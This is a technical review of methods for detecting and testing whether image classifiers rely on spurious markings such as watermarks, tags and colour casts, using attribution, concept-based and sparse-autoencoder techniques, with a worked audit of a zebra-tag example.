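The simplest approach is to look for images with unusual activations, without using attribution. Anders and colleagues tested an existing method of this kind, spectral signatures, on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes. They made two altered versions of the dataset. In the first, they added a grey patch of 3 × 3 pixels to 25% of the airplane images and kept the correct labels. In the second, they added the patch to 10% of all images and relabelled those images as airplanes, as an attacker planting a backdoor might do.

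After training a small network on each version, they took all the images labelled "airplane" and found the direction v along which the network's activations varied most. If a(x) is the list of activations for image x and ā is the average list for the class, the outlier score is

τ = ((a(x) − ā) · v)².

The score separated patched from unpatched images perfectly for the relabelled images (AUROC 1.0), but its AUROC was barely above 0.5 for the correctly labelled airplanes.

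The relabelled images were easy to find because they showed cats, ships and other things that look nothing like airplanes. Anders and colleagues point out that the method detects these odd images rather than the patch. An airplane with a patch differs only slightly from other airplanes.

Suppose half of the airplanes are in the sky and half are on a runway, and this difference moves the activations by 4 units along one direction. The variance along that direction is ½ × ½ × 4² = 4. If the patch moves the activations by 2 units along another direction in a quarter of the images, its variance is ¼ × ¾ × 2² = 0.75. The method will therefore use the sky-and-runway direction, and the score will be unrelated to the patch. If every airplane had the patch, its variance would be 1 × 0 × 2² = 0, so a marking shared by the whole class could not create outliers.

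The experiment is weak evidence about markings that a network relies on. The two networks classified only 49.1% and 46.6% of clean validation images correctly. Anders and colleagues also did not measure whether the first network used the patch, and if it mostly ignored the patch, there was little to find.

### The best layer depends on the marking

SpRAy, which clusters heatmaps, can also cluster the attributions at a layer inside the network. Delzer and Bender explain that this might help because overlapping features that a pixel map cannot separate, such as a background texture and a colour cast, may activate different channels deeper in the network. But a person can't view attributions from deep layers as a meaningful picture, so the analysis relies more on clustering.

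Anders and colleagues compared a VGG-16 network's input with several of its layers, numbered from 2 to 10 and all before the last convolutional layer. They used the separability score from their search of ImageNet. A high score means that a class's attributions fall into clearly separate groups.

For "laptop" and "mountain bike", the score was highest at the input. The cluster that contributed most to it contained the near-identical computer-generated laptops for "laptop", and pictures with a grey border and a watermark for "mountain bike". For "swimming trunks", the score peaked at layer 4. To find the images responsible, the researchers divided the class into 32 clusters and measured how far the score fell without each one. The two most influential clusters contained good pictures of swimming trunks. The third contained bare male torsos, which often appear with swimming trunks but should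 not identify them. Someone who checked only the top cluster would have missed this problem, even at the layer with the highest score.

Anders and colleagues suggest that simple artifacts separate best near the input and complex ones deeper in the network. Three classes are too few to establish this, but a retraining experiment also supports it. They calculated a direction in a layer's activations to represent each of four artifacts. They then fine-tuned the network while mixing that direction into the activations of a random half of the images, regardless of class, so that it no longer indicated any one class. They kept the chosen layer and all earlier layers fixed. They did this separately at the input (layer 0), layer 4 and layer 10, and tested each network with the direction added to every validation image.

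The puzzle-piece pattern from the "jigsaw puzzle" class was best handled at the input, and the mannequin head from the "stole" class at layer 10. At the best layer for each artifact, accuracy was almost as high with the added direction as without it, and accuracy on ordinary images did not drop.

These results have two limitations. The test added the same direction the researchers used in training, so a network could pass it even if the direction represented the artifact badly. This apparently happened with a coloured pattern in the "ocarina" class, where LRP maps showed that the retrained network still used part of the pattern. The added direction also differs from layer to layer, so the scores for layers 0 and 10 come from slightly different tests.

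Analyzing deeper layers is clearly not always better. Someone who doesn't know what the marking is has to try several layers. Grad-CAM is a poor substitute for these analyses at intermediate layers because it gives each channel a single weight, which works badly away from the end of the network.

### Splitting a heatmap by channel

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) extends LRP to produce a separate map for each channel. Concept relevance propagation (CRP) passes the class score back through selected channels of one layer and sets the other channels' shares to zero. The map shows which parts of the image contributed to the score through the selected channels, and the sum of its values shows how much those channels contributed.

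Suppose a model's score of 10 for "horse" comes from a channel that responds to fur (6) and a channel that responds to lettering (4), and the lettering is a watermark across the horse. Grad-CAM shows one bright area, while CRP gives a map for each channel, one summing to 6 and the other to 4. CRP can therefore separate the watermark from the horse even though both maps cover the same pixels.

A channel's map doesn't show what the channel responds to, so Achtibat and colleagues also collect the images in which the channel contributed most to a class score. They found that choosing images by activation alone can mislead. On a photograph of a remote control, several channels that respond to buttons were active, but those for round buttons counted towards "remote control" while one for the layout of a computer keyboard counted against it.

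Achtibat and colleagues tried CRP on a VGG-16 network and an ImageNet photograph of a safe with a watermark across the middle. An ordinary LRP map had already highlighted the watermark, but CRP showed that the main channels involved, in the tenth of the network's 13 convolutional layers, responded to white strokes in written characters. The researchers also switched off the 20 most relevant channels one after another. They found that the watermark channels had helped the prediction, but the network could still recognise the safe without them.

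They looked for other classes in which one of these channels, number 361, contributed strongly, and found similar watermarks in images from "whistle", "mop", "screw", "mosquito net" and "can opener". Many of the watermarks were so faint that a person could easily overlook them. Someone inspecting heatmaps class by class would have had to notice the watermark separately in each one.

The same channel also helped the network recognise a puma's whiskers and a spider's web, so removing the channel would damage legitimate predictions. A person has to decide which uses are legitimate.

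CRP can also produce a concept atlas, which divides an image into regions and labels each with the channel that contributed most there. In the main example, a photograph of a woodpecker, channels for a red spot and black eyes contribute most on the head, and channels for dots contribute most on the body. An atlas could make a lettering channel easy to notice in the middle of a cardboard box, but the woodpecker example doesn't test this.

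Achtibat and colleagues also compared CRP with Grad-CAM in a user study. They trained two classifiers, one of which had learned to use a thick black border. Participants saw explanations for images with the border and had to say whether the border had affected the prediction, a question that random guessing would get right 50% of the time.

| Explanation | Correct when the border mattered | Correct when it did not |
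|---|---|---|
| CRP with example images | 89.1% | 72.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 74.9% | 52.6% |
| Integrated gradients | 53.7% | 49.7% |

LRP and SHAP did worse than Grad-CAM. CRP's advantage was larger when the classifier ignored the border, where participants wrongly blamed the border 27.4% of the time with CRP and 47.4% with Grad-CAM. A map that shows what the evidence is as well as where it is may therefore reduce false alarms. However, participants knew that the border was the suspected artifact, so the study doesn't show that CRP helps people find one they don't already suspect. They also rated CRP's explanations as the least clear, while those who saw integrated gradients were the most confident and the least accurate.

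### Watermarks spread over several channels

A watermark may share its channels with other features. Suppose it adds 3 to the activations of two channels, while the edge of a cardboard box adds 1 to the first and subtracts 1 from the second. Where they overlap, the activations are 4 and 2. If each unit of the first channel adds 1 to the "carton" score and each unit of the second adds 0.5, the channels contribute 4 and 1, for a total of 5. The watermark accounts for 3 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 4.5 of that total and the edge for the remaining 0.5, so neither channel's contribution equals the watermark's.

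Chormai, Herrmann and colleagues (2022), in *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant Subspaces*, look for such combinations automatically. Their method, disentangled relevant subspace analysis (DRSA), divides a layer's activations into a fixed number of subspaces, which are sets of directions at right angles to one another. If the columns of a matrix Uₖ are the directions in subspace k, a is the list of activations at one position, and c lists how much each unit of activation contributes to the score, the subspace contributes

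Rₖ = (Uₖᵀa) · (Uₖᵀc).

The contributions of the subspaces add up to the layer's total. DRSA chooses the directions so that each subspace contributes very strongly in some places, while the total is spread fairly evenly among the subspaces. Like CRP, it can then draw a separate map for each.

Chormai and colleagues applied DRSA to the "carton" class, in which earlier work had found a watermark in Chinese characters. They extracted four subspaces from a VGG-16 network, again at the tenth convolutional layer. The map for one subspace clearly highlighted the watermark. The size of that subspace's contribution separated marked images from unmarked ones with an AUROC of 0.909, compared with 0.842 for the best of four SpRAy clusters.

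They also checked whether the subspace affected predictions. Adding the watermark to 25% of the images from similar classes, such as envelopes and crates, reduced accuracy from about 82% to 76%. Subtracting the subspace's unusually high contributions from the "carton" score recovered 3.6 percentage points. The subspace therefore captured much, but not all, of the network's reliance on the watermark.

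DRSA needs no labels for the marking, but a person has to look at examples to recognise which subspace contains it. That was easier here because Chormai and colleagues already knew about the watermark. DRSA's advantage over SpRAy is modest and comes from a single class.

DRSA may have a more important advantage when every image in a class is marked. SpRAy compares whole images, so it needs some without the watermark, whereas DRSA compares positions within images. In the main experiments, it used 20 random positions from each of 500 images per class. Even if every carton image had a watermark, most positions would not, and that contrast might be enough to give the watermark its own subspace. This wouldn't work for a colour cast that affects every position equally. Chormai and colleagues did not test a fully marked class.

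### A direction for a known marking

A concept activation vector (CAV) starts from the opposite end, with a marking that someone has already thought of. One collects images with the marking and images without it, records their activations at a chosen layer, and trains a linear classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier's weights form the vector v, which points from unmarked towards marked. The sensitivity of the class score S to the marking is then

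∂S/∂a · v,

the rate at which the score rises as the activations move in that direction. Anders and colleagues used CAVs to represent the artifacts in their retraining experiment.

Delzer and Bender explain that the marked and unmarked images should usually come from the same class. Suppose a layer has one channel for horses and one for a tag. A tagged horse has activations (1, 1), an untagged horse (1, 0) and an untagged dog (0, 0). Comparing tagged horses with untagged dogs gives the direction (1, 1), which mixes horse and tag, while comparing them with untagged horses gives (0, 1), which is the tag alone.

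The mistake can produce a false alarm even when the tag doesn't affect the network's score. If the gradient of the horse score is (3, 0), the correct direction gives a sensitivity of zero, but the mixed direction, rescaled to length 1, gives about 2.1.

Even with images from one class, a linear classifier can produce a poor vector, because it may give weight to a channel unrelated to the tag in order to cancel noise in another channel. Delzer and Bender describe an alternative, the pattern CAV, which divides the covariance between the activations and the marked-or-unmarked label by the label's variance. For a binary label, this equals the average activations of the marked images minus those of the unmarked ones, so a channel that only cancels noise gets a value near zero.

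Removing the direction of such vectors from the activations can test whether they captured the spurious feature. Delzer and Bender did this with their face classifier, which had learned to use the opacity of a watermark, and then fine-tuned the later layers. Average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and watermark rose from 51.3% to 65.9%. This suggests that the vector captured part of the watermark, although some of the gain may have come from the fine-tuning. The method also required true labels for the watermark and an extensive search for the best layer and other settings.

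If every horse has a tag, there are no untagged horses to train on. A developer could paste the tag onto some images of another class to get both tagged and untagged examples, but could then also run the network on the altered images and see whether its predictions change. CAVs are therefore best suited to confirming a suspicion. This fits the earlier user study, in which concept scores exposed the tag only after someone had tested for it specifically.

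The network may also have information about the marking even if no direction for it is found. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, found that after they removed a feature's direction from a vision model's activations, a quadratic classifier could sometimes still recover the feature. For example, if a channel's activation is 0 on unmarked images and +1 or −1 equally often on marked ones, both groups average 0, but the squared activation is 0 on every unmarked image and 1 on every marked one.

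### Channels unlike the rest

DORA (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) looks for suspicious channels without using any images from the dataset. It is based on the idea that a channel that detects watermarks will differ noticeably from channels that respond to fur, wheels or leaves.

For each channel in a layer, DORA generates a few artificial images that activate the channel as strongly as possible. It then records how strongly every channel in the layer responds to those images, which gives each channel a list of responses. The distance between two channels depends on the angle θ between their lists:

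d = √((1 − cos θ)/2).

Channels with similar responses have a distance near 0. An outlier detection program then flags the channels furthest from their neighbours, and a person examines the artificial images for each flagged channel.

Bykov and colleagues applied this to three networks trained on ImageNet. The program flagged about 1% of the 512 channels in ResNet-18's final feature layer. The artificial images for one of them, channel 154, resembled Chinese characters. To confirm that the channel responded to such characters, the researchers added random ones to ordinary photographs. The channel's activation distinguished the altered photographs from the originals with an AUROC of 0.94, and its nearest neighbours also responded to the characters. In MobileNetV2, 4 of the 13 flagged channels had similar patterns.

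The result depends on how many channels a person inspects. In DenseNet-121, flagging 1% of the channels revealed a detector for Chinese characters, but the researchers found one for Latin letters only after flagging 3.5%, or 35 channels.

Many unusual channels are harmless. In a ResNet-50 trained to match images with captions, the strongest outlier responded to white backgrounds, and most of the others seemed to detect rare but natural things. DORA also doesn't measure whether the network relies on a channel. An AUROC of 0.94 shows that the channel detects lettering, but the classifier might give the channel little weight.

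These detectors can survive fine-tuning on a new task. Bykov and colleagues fine-tuned all the layers of DenseNet-121 on chest X-rays, and the Latin-letter channel's AUROC fell only from 0.84 to 0.81. A network meant to diagnose lung disease can therefore start with a detector for hospital labels.

Because DORA ignores classes, it doesn't need unmarked images of a marked class. However, Bykov and colleagues warn that it may fail when many channels represent the artifact, since those channels no longer look unusual. This could happen in a network trained to recognise zebras mainly by a watermark. The networks in their study had 1,000 classes and only a few channels for lettering.

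The text detectors in all three of these networks were found in the final feature layer, where people usually compute Grad-CAM. DORA and Grad-CAM use the same depth here, so DORA's advantage comes from examining the channels individually.

### Sparse autoencoders

A channel that responds to both whiskers and lettering is hard to interpret with any of these methods. A sparse autoencoder is a small additional network meant to split such mixtures into simpler features. It converts a layer's activations, a, into a much longer list of features, f, and then reconstructs a from f. Training rewards accurate reconstruction and penalises active features, so only a few are active at a time. One feature may respond to lettering alone.

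The method also works on transformers. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes training autoencoders on the activations of image patches in transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2. A user can select a patch and see other images that activate the same features. If an attribution map highlights a corner of an image, the user could check whether the network responds to the same thing in other images.

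Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, applied an autoencoder to the final feature stage of ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, trained to identify types of aircraft. Several features corresponded to recognisable parts of an aircraft. To test whether a selection of these features affected the output, Sharma blurred the relevant image patches and suppressed the features inside the network, then measured how the class scores changed. But some features responded to several unrelated things, and the evidence could be located only coarsely, much as with Grad-CAM.

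Sharma also measured how strongly each feature favoured particular classes. This could help find a marking shared by a class, but a person still has to look at the patches to identify it. A feature that is active only for one type of aircraft might represent the shape of its tail or the name of the agency that photographed it.

Fel and colleagues automated the identification of spurious features from an autoencoder. They used CheXpert, a large collection of chest X-rays, in a setting where a spurious feature was tied to the diagnosis. They then trained the classifier with a penalty on the spurious features, equal to the average of ν², where ν is the attribution of the output to a feature's direction. The network can still represent the feature as long as its output doesn't depend on it. Accuracy in the worst-performing group of patients rose to its ceiling.

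This is the most promising recent result for finding markings with less human effort. But measuring accuracy in the worst group requires knowing what the spurious feature is, so the result doesn't show how well the automated search would do on a marking that nobody suspects. A program also can't determine from the activations alone whether a feature is medically meaningful. That judgement has to come from another source, such as a doctor, a written rule or another model.

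Fel and colleagues also tested the penalty on a version of Waterbirds, a set of bird photographs, in which the background always matched the type of bird. With the background penalized, a classifier built on DINOv2 again reached ceiling accuracy in the worst group. A network can therefore learn to use the bird even when the background predicts the label perfectly, once someone has identified the background as the problem.

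### What these methods add to Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM needs no labels for the marking. A person only has to notice a suspicious bright area and guess what it contains. The other methods provide more information, but most also require more decisions.

| Method | What it can reveal that Grad-CAM does not | What it needs | What a person must still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spectral signatures | Images with unusual activations | Class labels | Inspect the images |
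| SpRAy at inner layers | Groups of images that the network handles differently | Many images of a class, some of them unmarked | Choose a layer and judge the clusters |
| CRP | What a channel responds to and which classes use it | Example images | Interpret the channels and decide which uses are legitimate |
| DRSA | Evidence spread over several channels | Many images of a class | Recognise the marking among the subspaces |
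| CAV | Sensitivity to one named feature | Marked and unmarked images of the same class | Think of the marking in advance |
| DORA | Unusual channels | The network alone | Decide which outliers are harmful and test for reliance |
| Sparse autoencoder | Features that share a channel | A large set of activations | Review the features or define what counts as spurious |

Of these studies, only the CRP study with the black border compared its method directly with Grad-CAM in a test with people. Chormai and colleagues compared DRSA with SpRAy, and the earlier user study compared concept scores with SmoothGrad. The studies of spectral signatures, DORA and aircraft features did not test whether Grad-CAM would have revealed the same things.

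For a small tag in an empty corner, Grad-CAM may well be enough, because the location alone reveals the tag. The case for examining individual channels or features is stronger when a watermark lies across the object or a channel responds to several things. The "safe" example showed that it is also stronger when many classes share a faint marking.

There is the least evidence about markings that appear on every image of a class. CRP, DRSA, DORA and sparse autoencoders don't depend on a contrast between marked and unmarked images of that class, so they should have an advantage over SpRAy and CAVs. To test this, researchers would have to train a network on a fully marked class and ask people who don't know what the marking is to find it, some using Grad-CAM and others using one of these methods.

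## How can a suspected reliance be tested?

When a heatmap highlights the corner that contains a marking, the next step is to change only the marking and compare the model's outputs. Finding the marking represented inside the network does not show that the model relies on it, because a network can represent a feature without using it. *ICON decomposition* (2026) describes a test that inserted a timestamp and a microscope lens into skin photographs at controlled rates. In that test, concept activation vectors (CAVs) and simple classifiers trained on the activations flagged artifacts that the model had never learned.

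### Removing the marking

Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, measure reliance as the drop in the predicted class's score when a visual cue is removed, whether or not the predicted label changes. If "zebra" leads the next class by 10 points on a photograph and the animal's tag supplies 3 of them, the network relies on the tag even though it would still predict "zebra" without it.

A drop in one score can mislead if the other scores drop as well. With two classes, it is safer to compare the lead with the tag (image x) and without it (image x′):

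effect = [S_zebra(x) − S_horse(x)] − [S_zebra(x′) − S_horse(x′)].

If both scores fall by 3, the effect is zero, because the tag made no difference to the choice between zebra and horse.

The easiest way to remove a tag is to cover it with a black box. But if the network has never seen a black box, the box itself may change the output, for instance because it resembles the dark border in images of another class. One control is to cover an area of the same size in another corner, which shows how much any box changes the output. Another is to make the same change to images that never had the tag, as Nauta and colleagues did when they filled in random ovals with artificial skin. Only a change larger than those in the controls is evidence about the tag.

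Filling the area with realistic background is better, but *MedQA-MM* (2026), which catalogues shortcuts in medical image questions, warns that repair tools leave blur, seams or odd texture that can become a new cue. Wang and Lu therefore discard image pairs in which the removal failed, altered other content or left conspicuous traces. They also discard pairs in which the cue had little effect, which suits their study of influential cues. An audit should keep those pairs, because discarding them would make the reliance look more common than it is.

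The original pixels are sometimes beyond recovery. Anders and colleagues model a watermark as a blend in which each new pixel value is (1 − a) · old + a · mark, where a is the opacity. Solving for the old value gives

old = (new − a · mark)/(1 − a).

At an opacity of 0.5, this recovers the photograph well. At 0.9, it multiplies any rounding error by ten, and at 1 it fails because none of the photograph is left.

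The result of removing a marking can be hard to interpret even when the edited image looks clean. *PRISM* (2025) describes a generator that erased medical devices from chest X-rays. The original classifier still labelled the edited images as containing devices, probably because it had learned to use fluid around the lungs as a sign of a device, since the two often occurred together in its training data. But faint traces of the device could produce the same result. A classifier retrained with the edited images correctly classified the devices as absent, although it could have learned to recognise the editing.

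Switching off the bright cell in the last convolutional layer, instead of editing the image, can understate the model's reliance on a cue. Wang and Lu ran each image with and without the cue, then replaced the activations at the cue's location with those from the version without it, one layer at a time. In early layers, this undid most of the cue's effect on the score. In later layers, the effect had spread to other locations, and the same replacement eventually changed little. If removing a tag from the photograph lowers the score by 4, but replacing its cells in a late layer lowers it by only 0.8, the late-layer test misses four fifths of the reliance.

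### Inserting the marking into other classes

Inserting the tag into other images avoids guessing what was under it. If the network relies on the tag as a sign of "zebra", pasting it onto horses should raise their zebra scores. In the horse-tag case, pasting the tag onto a picture of a car made a classifier detect a horse.

Insertion and removal tests are most convincing together. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* reports an experiment in which a growing share of the dog images in a training set carried a patch. As the share rose, the network increasingly misclassified ships with the patch as dogs, and it did worse on dogs without the patch.

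In the best-known insertion test, Anders and colleagues pasted artifacts found by SpRAy into every validation image from 100 ImageNet classes. For each artifact, they compared two versions of a VGG-16 network after ten more rounds of training. One version trained on the ordinary images, and the other trained with the artifact pasted into images from every class, so that the artifact no longer indicated a particular class.

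| Artifact | Effect of pasting it into every validation image | Effect of retraining with it in all classes |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzle-piece pattern ("jigsaw puzzle") | Accuracy collapsed | Accuracy returned to about 50% |
| Chinese watermark ("carton") | Clear loss | Clear improvement |
| Mannequin head ("stole") | Some loss | Slight improvement |
| Watermark ("garbage truck") | Very small loss | Little or no improvement |

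The puzzle pattern covers much of the picture, so it could have caused some of the collapse by hiding the objects. The retrained network provides a control. It classified about half of the same patterned images correctly, so the objects were often visible enough to recognise.

The garbage-truck watermark was bright on the LRP maps but had only a small effect. This shows that brightness is a poor guide to how much damage a marking can do, but it doesn't prove the maps wrong. If the watermark adds 2 points to a panda photograph's "garbage truck" score, but the "panda" score was 9 points higher, the network still predicts "panda" and its accuracy doesn't change. Removing the watermark from the truck photographs and measuring their scores would have been a fairer test, because the maps described those photographs.

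Some features are hard to paste into an image, so Anders and colleagues also inserted them as directions in the network's activations. For skin images, they added the direction for colour patches at a late layer. The average probability of the correct class fell from 0.97 to 0.11, and the average probability of "melanocytic nevus", the harmless class with the patches, rose from 0.51 to 0.94. A direction may also represent features other than the intended one. In a face classifier, adding the direction for shirt collars raised the average probability of "male" from 0.51 to 0.94, but the direction also partly represented uncovered ears.

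### Random watermarks in 20 networks

*Mark My Words* (Bykov, Müller and Höhne, 2023) tested whether other classes also respond to Chinese lettering like the watermark on cartons. The test covered 20 networks trained on ImageNet, including AlexNet, GoogLeNet, MobileNet, several versions of VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, and two transformers, ViT and BEiT.

The researchers made four watermarked copies of each of 998 ImageNet photographs, one each with Chinese characters, Latin letters, Hindi characters and digits. Each watermark was a random string of seven symbols at a random position. For every class, they used AUROC to measure how well the class's score alone separated the marked copies from the originals.

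Chinese characters had by far the strongest effect. Besides "carton", the classes that responded most included "monitor", "broom", "apron" and "safe", which have no natural connection with Chinese text. The other scripts mainly raised the scores of classes such as "web site" and "book jacket", where text is a reasonable clue. These scripts also served as a control. They covered a similar amount of the picture, so if hiding part of the object had caused the response, all four scripts should have had similar effects.

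In GoogLeNet, as many as 285 of the 1,000 class scores were sensitive to the Chinese characters. Some class scores fell rather than rose when the characters appeared. Someone who tests only the class in which a watermark was first noticed would miss these effects.

Even if a class's score is sensitive to a marking, the prediction may not change, because the scores of competing classes may rise too. An earlier study that Bykov and colleagues cite provides better evidence about predictions. It found that adding transparent Chinese watermarks to the ImageNet validation images lowered performance by 10.6% on average. Neither experiment used Grad-CAM, so they don't show whether its maps would have identified the same classes.

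### Images from another source

Testing a model on photographs from another agency or hospital requires no image editing. If the model relied on the tag, it should do worse on zebra photographs without the tag. *MedQA-MM* recommends keeping all the images from some sources out of training, and cropping borders that could identify a source.

Testing on data from a new source changes many things at once. The slides in Delzer and Bender's cancer experiment came from two hospitals with different colour casts. If a network failed on slides from a third hospital, it might have relied on the colour, but the failure might also be due to a different scanner or mix of patients. Good results can also mislead if the new source uses the same tag.

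Pasting the original tag onto the new zebra images can show whether the missing tag caused the failure. If accuracy rises from 45% to 90%, the missing tag accounted for most of the failure, but if it rises only to 50%, most of the failure had another cause.

The new set must also contain enough images. Delzer and Bender had only two validation images in each rare group, so each group's accuracy could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. With 100 images, the margin of error at 95% confidence is at most about 10 percentage points.

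### Counterfactual images

A counterfactual image shows how a picture would look if one thing about it were different. Some generators use the classifier to change the image as little as possible until its prediction flips. For their classifier of smiling faces, Delzer and Bender distinguish true counterfactuals, which change the mouth so that the person starts smiling, from false ones, which leave the mouth alone and make the watermark more opaque. A false counterfactual is evidence that the network relies on the watermark, and the share of false ones gives a rough measure of how often it does. Because the generator searches for any change that flips the prediction, nobody has to suspect the watermark in advance.

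A prediction can also flip for an uninformative reason, because barely visible noise can change a neural network's answer. Images altered in this way are called adversarial examples. A useful generator must therefore keep its images realistic and make changes that a person can see.

Other generators edit a feature that the user chooses, such as a medical device. Xing, Rasal and colleagues (2026) note in *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* that image generators often learn broad associations and struggle to change one thing in isolation. If every zebra in the training data had a tag, a generator asked to remove the tag might also weaken the stripes, so a lower zebra score would not show that the classifier relied on the tag.

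Xing and colleagues check their image edits in three ways. Asking for no change should return the same image, making a change and reversing it should restore the original, and separate classifiers should confirm that only the chosen feature changed. When they edited the direction from which the X-ray was taken, the classifiers found the intended view in 99.6% of images and the original sex in 94.8%, but the original status for fluid around the lungs in only 72.6%. Classifier mistakes may explain part of that shortfall, but an auditor still could not safely attribute a changed fluid diagnosis to the view alone.

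Human review of generated edits remains important. *RoentMod* (2025) points out that an earlier approach, which edited X-rays from text instructions, could introduce spurious changes and had not been evaluated by radiologists. For a tag in a fixed corner, copying and pasting takes less effort than using a generator and is easier to check. Generators are more useful for features such as blur or a person's sex, which can't be cut out and pasted.

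### When the map moves after retraining

After finding a fault, developers often retrain the network and compute new heatmaps. Even if the bright area has moved from the tag to the animal, the problem may remain.

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference with Grad-CAM. They trained ResNet-50 networks to classify 3,064 brain scans by tumour type. They also trained half of the networks to keep their Grad-CAM maps consistent when a scan was flipped or cropped. They then measured where the maps were bright and whether the bright areas affected the prediction.

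| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightest point inside the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% | Higher |
| Share of the map's brightness inside the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% | Higher |
| Insertion score (restore the brightest pixels first) | 0.73 | 0.78 | Higher |
| Deletion score (remove the brightest pixels first) | 0.36 | 0.41 | Lower |
| Region removal score | 0.57 | 0.57 | Higher |

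The maps moved towards the tumour, but the last three measures gave conflicting results on whether they now better reflected what the network used. The differences in the insertion and deletion scores were also no larger than the variation between groups of patients. These scores have the same weakness as the black box, since they depend on what replaces the removed pixels. The experiment therefore shows that a map can look better without consistent evidence that it is more accurate, but it doesn't prove that the networks relied on the same features as before.

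The garbage-truck watermark is a closer example. After Anders and colleagues retrained the network with the watermark in all classes, the LRP maps consistently gave it less weight, but accuracy on watermarked images was nearly the same as for the comparison network. The maps alone would have suggested a successful repair, although the insertion test had found almost nothing to repair. The maps are more likely to mislead when training directly penalises their brightness on the marking. Anders and colleagues cite work showing that a model's maps can be manipulated almost at will while its predictions stay the same.

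The reliable check is to repeat the removal and insertion tests, or to measure accuracy on images that break the link between the marking and the class. Delzer and Bender did the latter for five correction methods:

- **Deep feature reweighting** retrains the last layer on equal numbers of images from each combination of class and marking.
- **Group DRO** gives more weight in training to the combinations with the most errors.
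- **P-ClArC** removes the marking's direction from the activations.
- **RR-ClArC** penalises the network when its output is sensitive to that direction.
- **Counterfactual knowledge distillation (CFKD)** generates counterfactuals, asks a teacher to label them and adds the false ones to the training data with their original class.

The table shows average accuracy across the four combinations for the smile and cancer networks described earlier, with accuracy on the worst combination in brackets.

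| Method | Smiling, watermark opacity | Cancer, colour cast |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 51.3% (7.3%) | 55.3% (9.2%) |
| Deep feature reweighting | 57.5% (34.1%) | 63.2% (23.0%) |
| Group DRO | 56.3% (4.8%) | 72.6% (53.9%) |
| P-ClArC | 65.9% (27.6%) | 72.1% (62.6%) |
| RR-ClArC | 68.7% (32.6%) | 81.3% (68.7%) |
| CFKD | 79.6% (51.2%) | 78.7% (45.9%) |

CFKD had the highest average in six of the study's nine comparisons. Its teacher was a network trained on balanced data, which stood in for a human expert. The other four methods had no such teacher but needed labels for the marking. CFKD brought no improvement on another version of the cancer data, where the average stayed at 75.4% and the worst combination fell from 42.1% to 36.2%. It succeeded only partly with the watermark, as it was right about half the time on the worst combination of smile and watermark.

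When every image of one class has the marking and no image of the other does, CFKD is the only one of the five that still works. The other four need at least one class to contain real images both with and without the marking.

### A worked audit

Suppose all 1,000 zebra photographs in a dataset have an agency's tag in the bottom left corner, and none of the 1,000 horse photographs do. A network trained on 800 of each classifies 99% of the remaining 400 correctly. The numbers below are invented to show how to interpret each result.

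1. **Count the tags in both classes.** The shares are 100% and 0%, so the 99% accuracy is no evidence that the network recognises zebras.

2. **Compute Grad-CAM maps for "zebra" on the tagged zebras.** A bright corner justifies suspicion and shows where to test first. A dark corner doesn't clear the network, so the next steps are necessary either way.

3. **Remove the tag from the 200 held-out zebras.** Fill the corner with matching background, and as a control fill an equal area in the bottom right corner of the same photographs. If 120 zebras become horses without the tag and 4 do so in the control, the tag accounts for about 58 percentage points. Making the same repair to the empty corner of the horses checks whether the filling itself favours one class.

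4. **Paste the tag onto the 200 held-out horses.** As a control, paste a scrambled version with the same colours and size. If 150 horses become zebras with the real tag and 30 with the scrambled one, any conspicuous object in that corner can cause some errors, but the form of this tag causes most of them. The first share, 75%, is the "spurious score" from the study of unsuspected markings. Pasting the tag into other corners shows whether its position matters.

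5. **Test 100 untagged zebras from another source, then paste the tag onto them.** If accuracy rises from 45% to 93%, the reliance also affects photographs that nobody repaired, and the missing tag explains most of the failure.

Steps 3 and 4 can disagree. The table shows what each combination means after subtracting the controls.

| Removing the tag from zebras | Adding the tag to horses | Conclusion |
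|---|---|---|
| Changes many labels | Changes many labels | The tag often determines the answer, whichever animal is present |
| Changes few labels | Changes many labels | The network can recognise zebras without the tag, but tagged horses are at risk |
| Changes many labels | Changes few labels | The network probably needs both the tag and something else in the zebra photographs |
| Changes few labels | Changes few labels | The tag rarely determines the answer, though it may still shift the scores |

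In the last case, the developer should compare the leads before and after each edit, because a tag that shifts them by several points could still matter for difficult photographs. If no label changes in 200 images, the true rate of label changes for similar images is probably below 1.5%. That result applies only to this tag, in the positions and sizes tested.

6. **Retrain and repeat the tests.** The simplest repair is to paste the tag onto every training horse as well, so that it no longer separates the classes. Anders and colleagues prefer adding a marking to removing it, because the original pixels may be lost. But the new network would then never see an untagged picture, so it is worth including some zebras and horses with the corner filled in. If removal now changes 5 labels against 4 in the control, insertion changes hardly any, and accuracy on the outside zebras without tags reaches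 90%, the developer can conclude that the network no longer relies much on this tag. If the edited images pass but the outside zebras still fail, the network probably relies on something else that the agency's photographs share, and the audit starts again with a new suspect.
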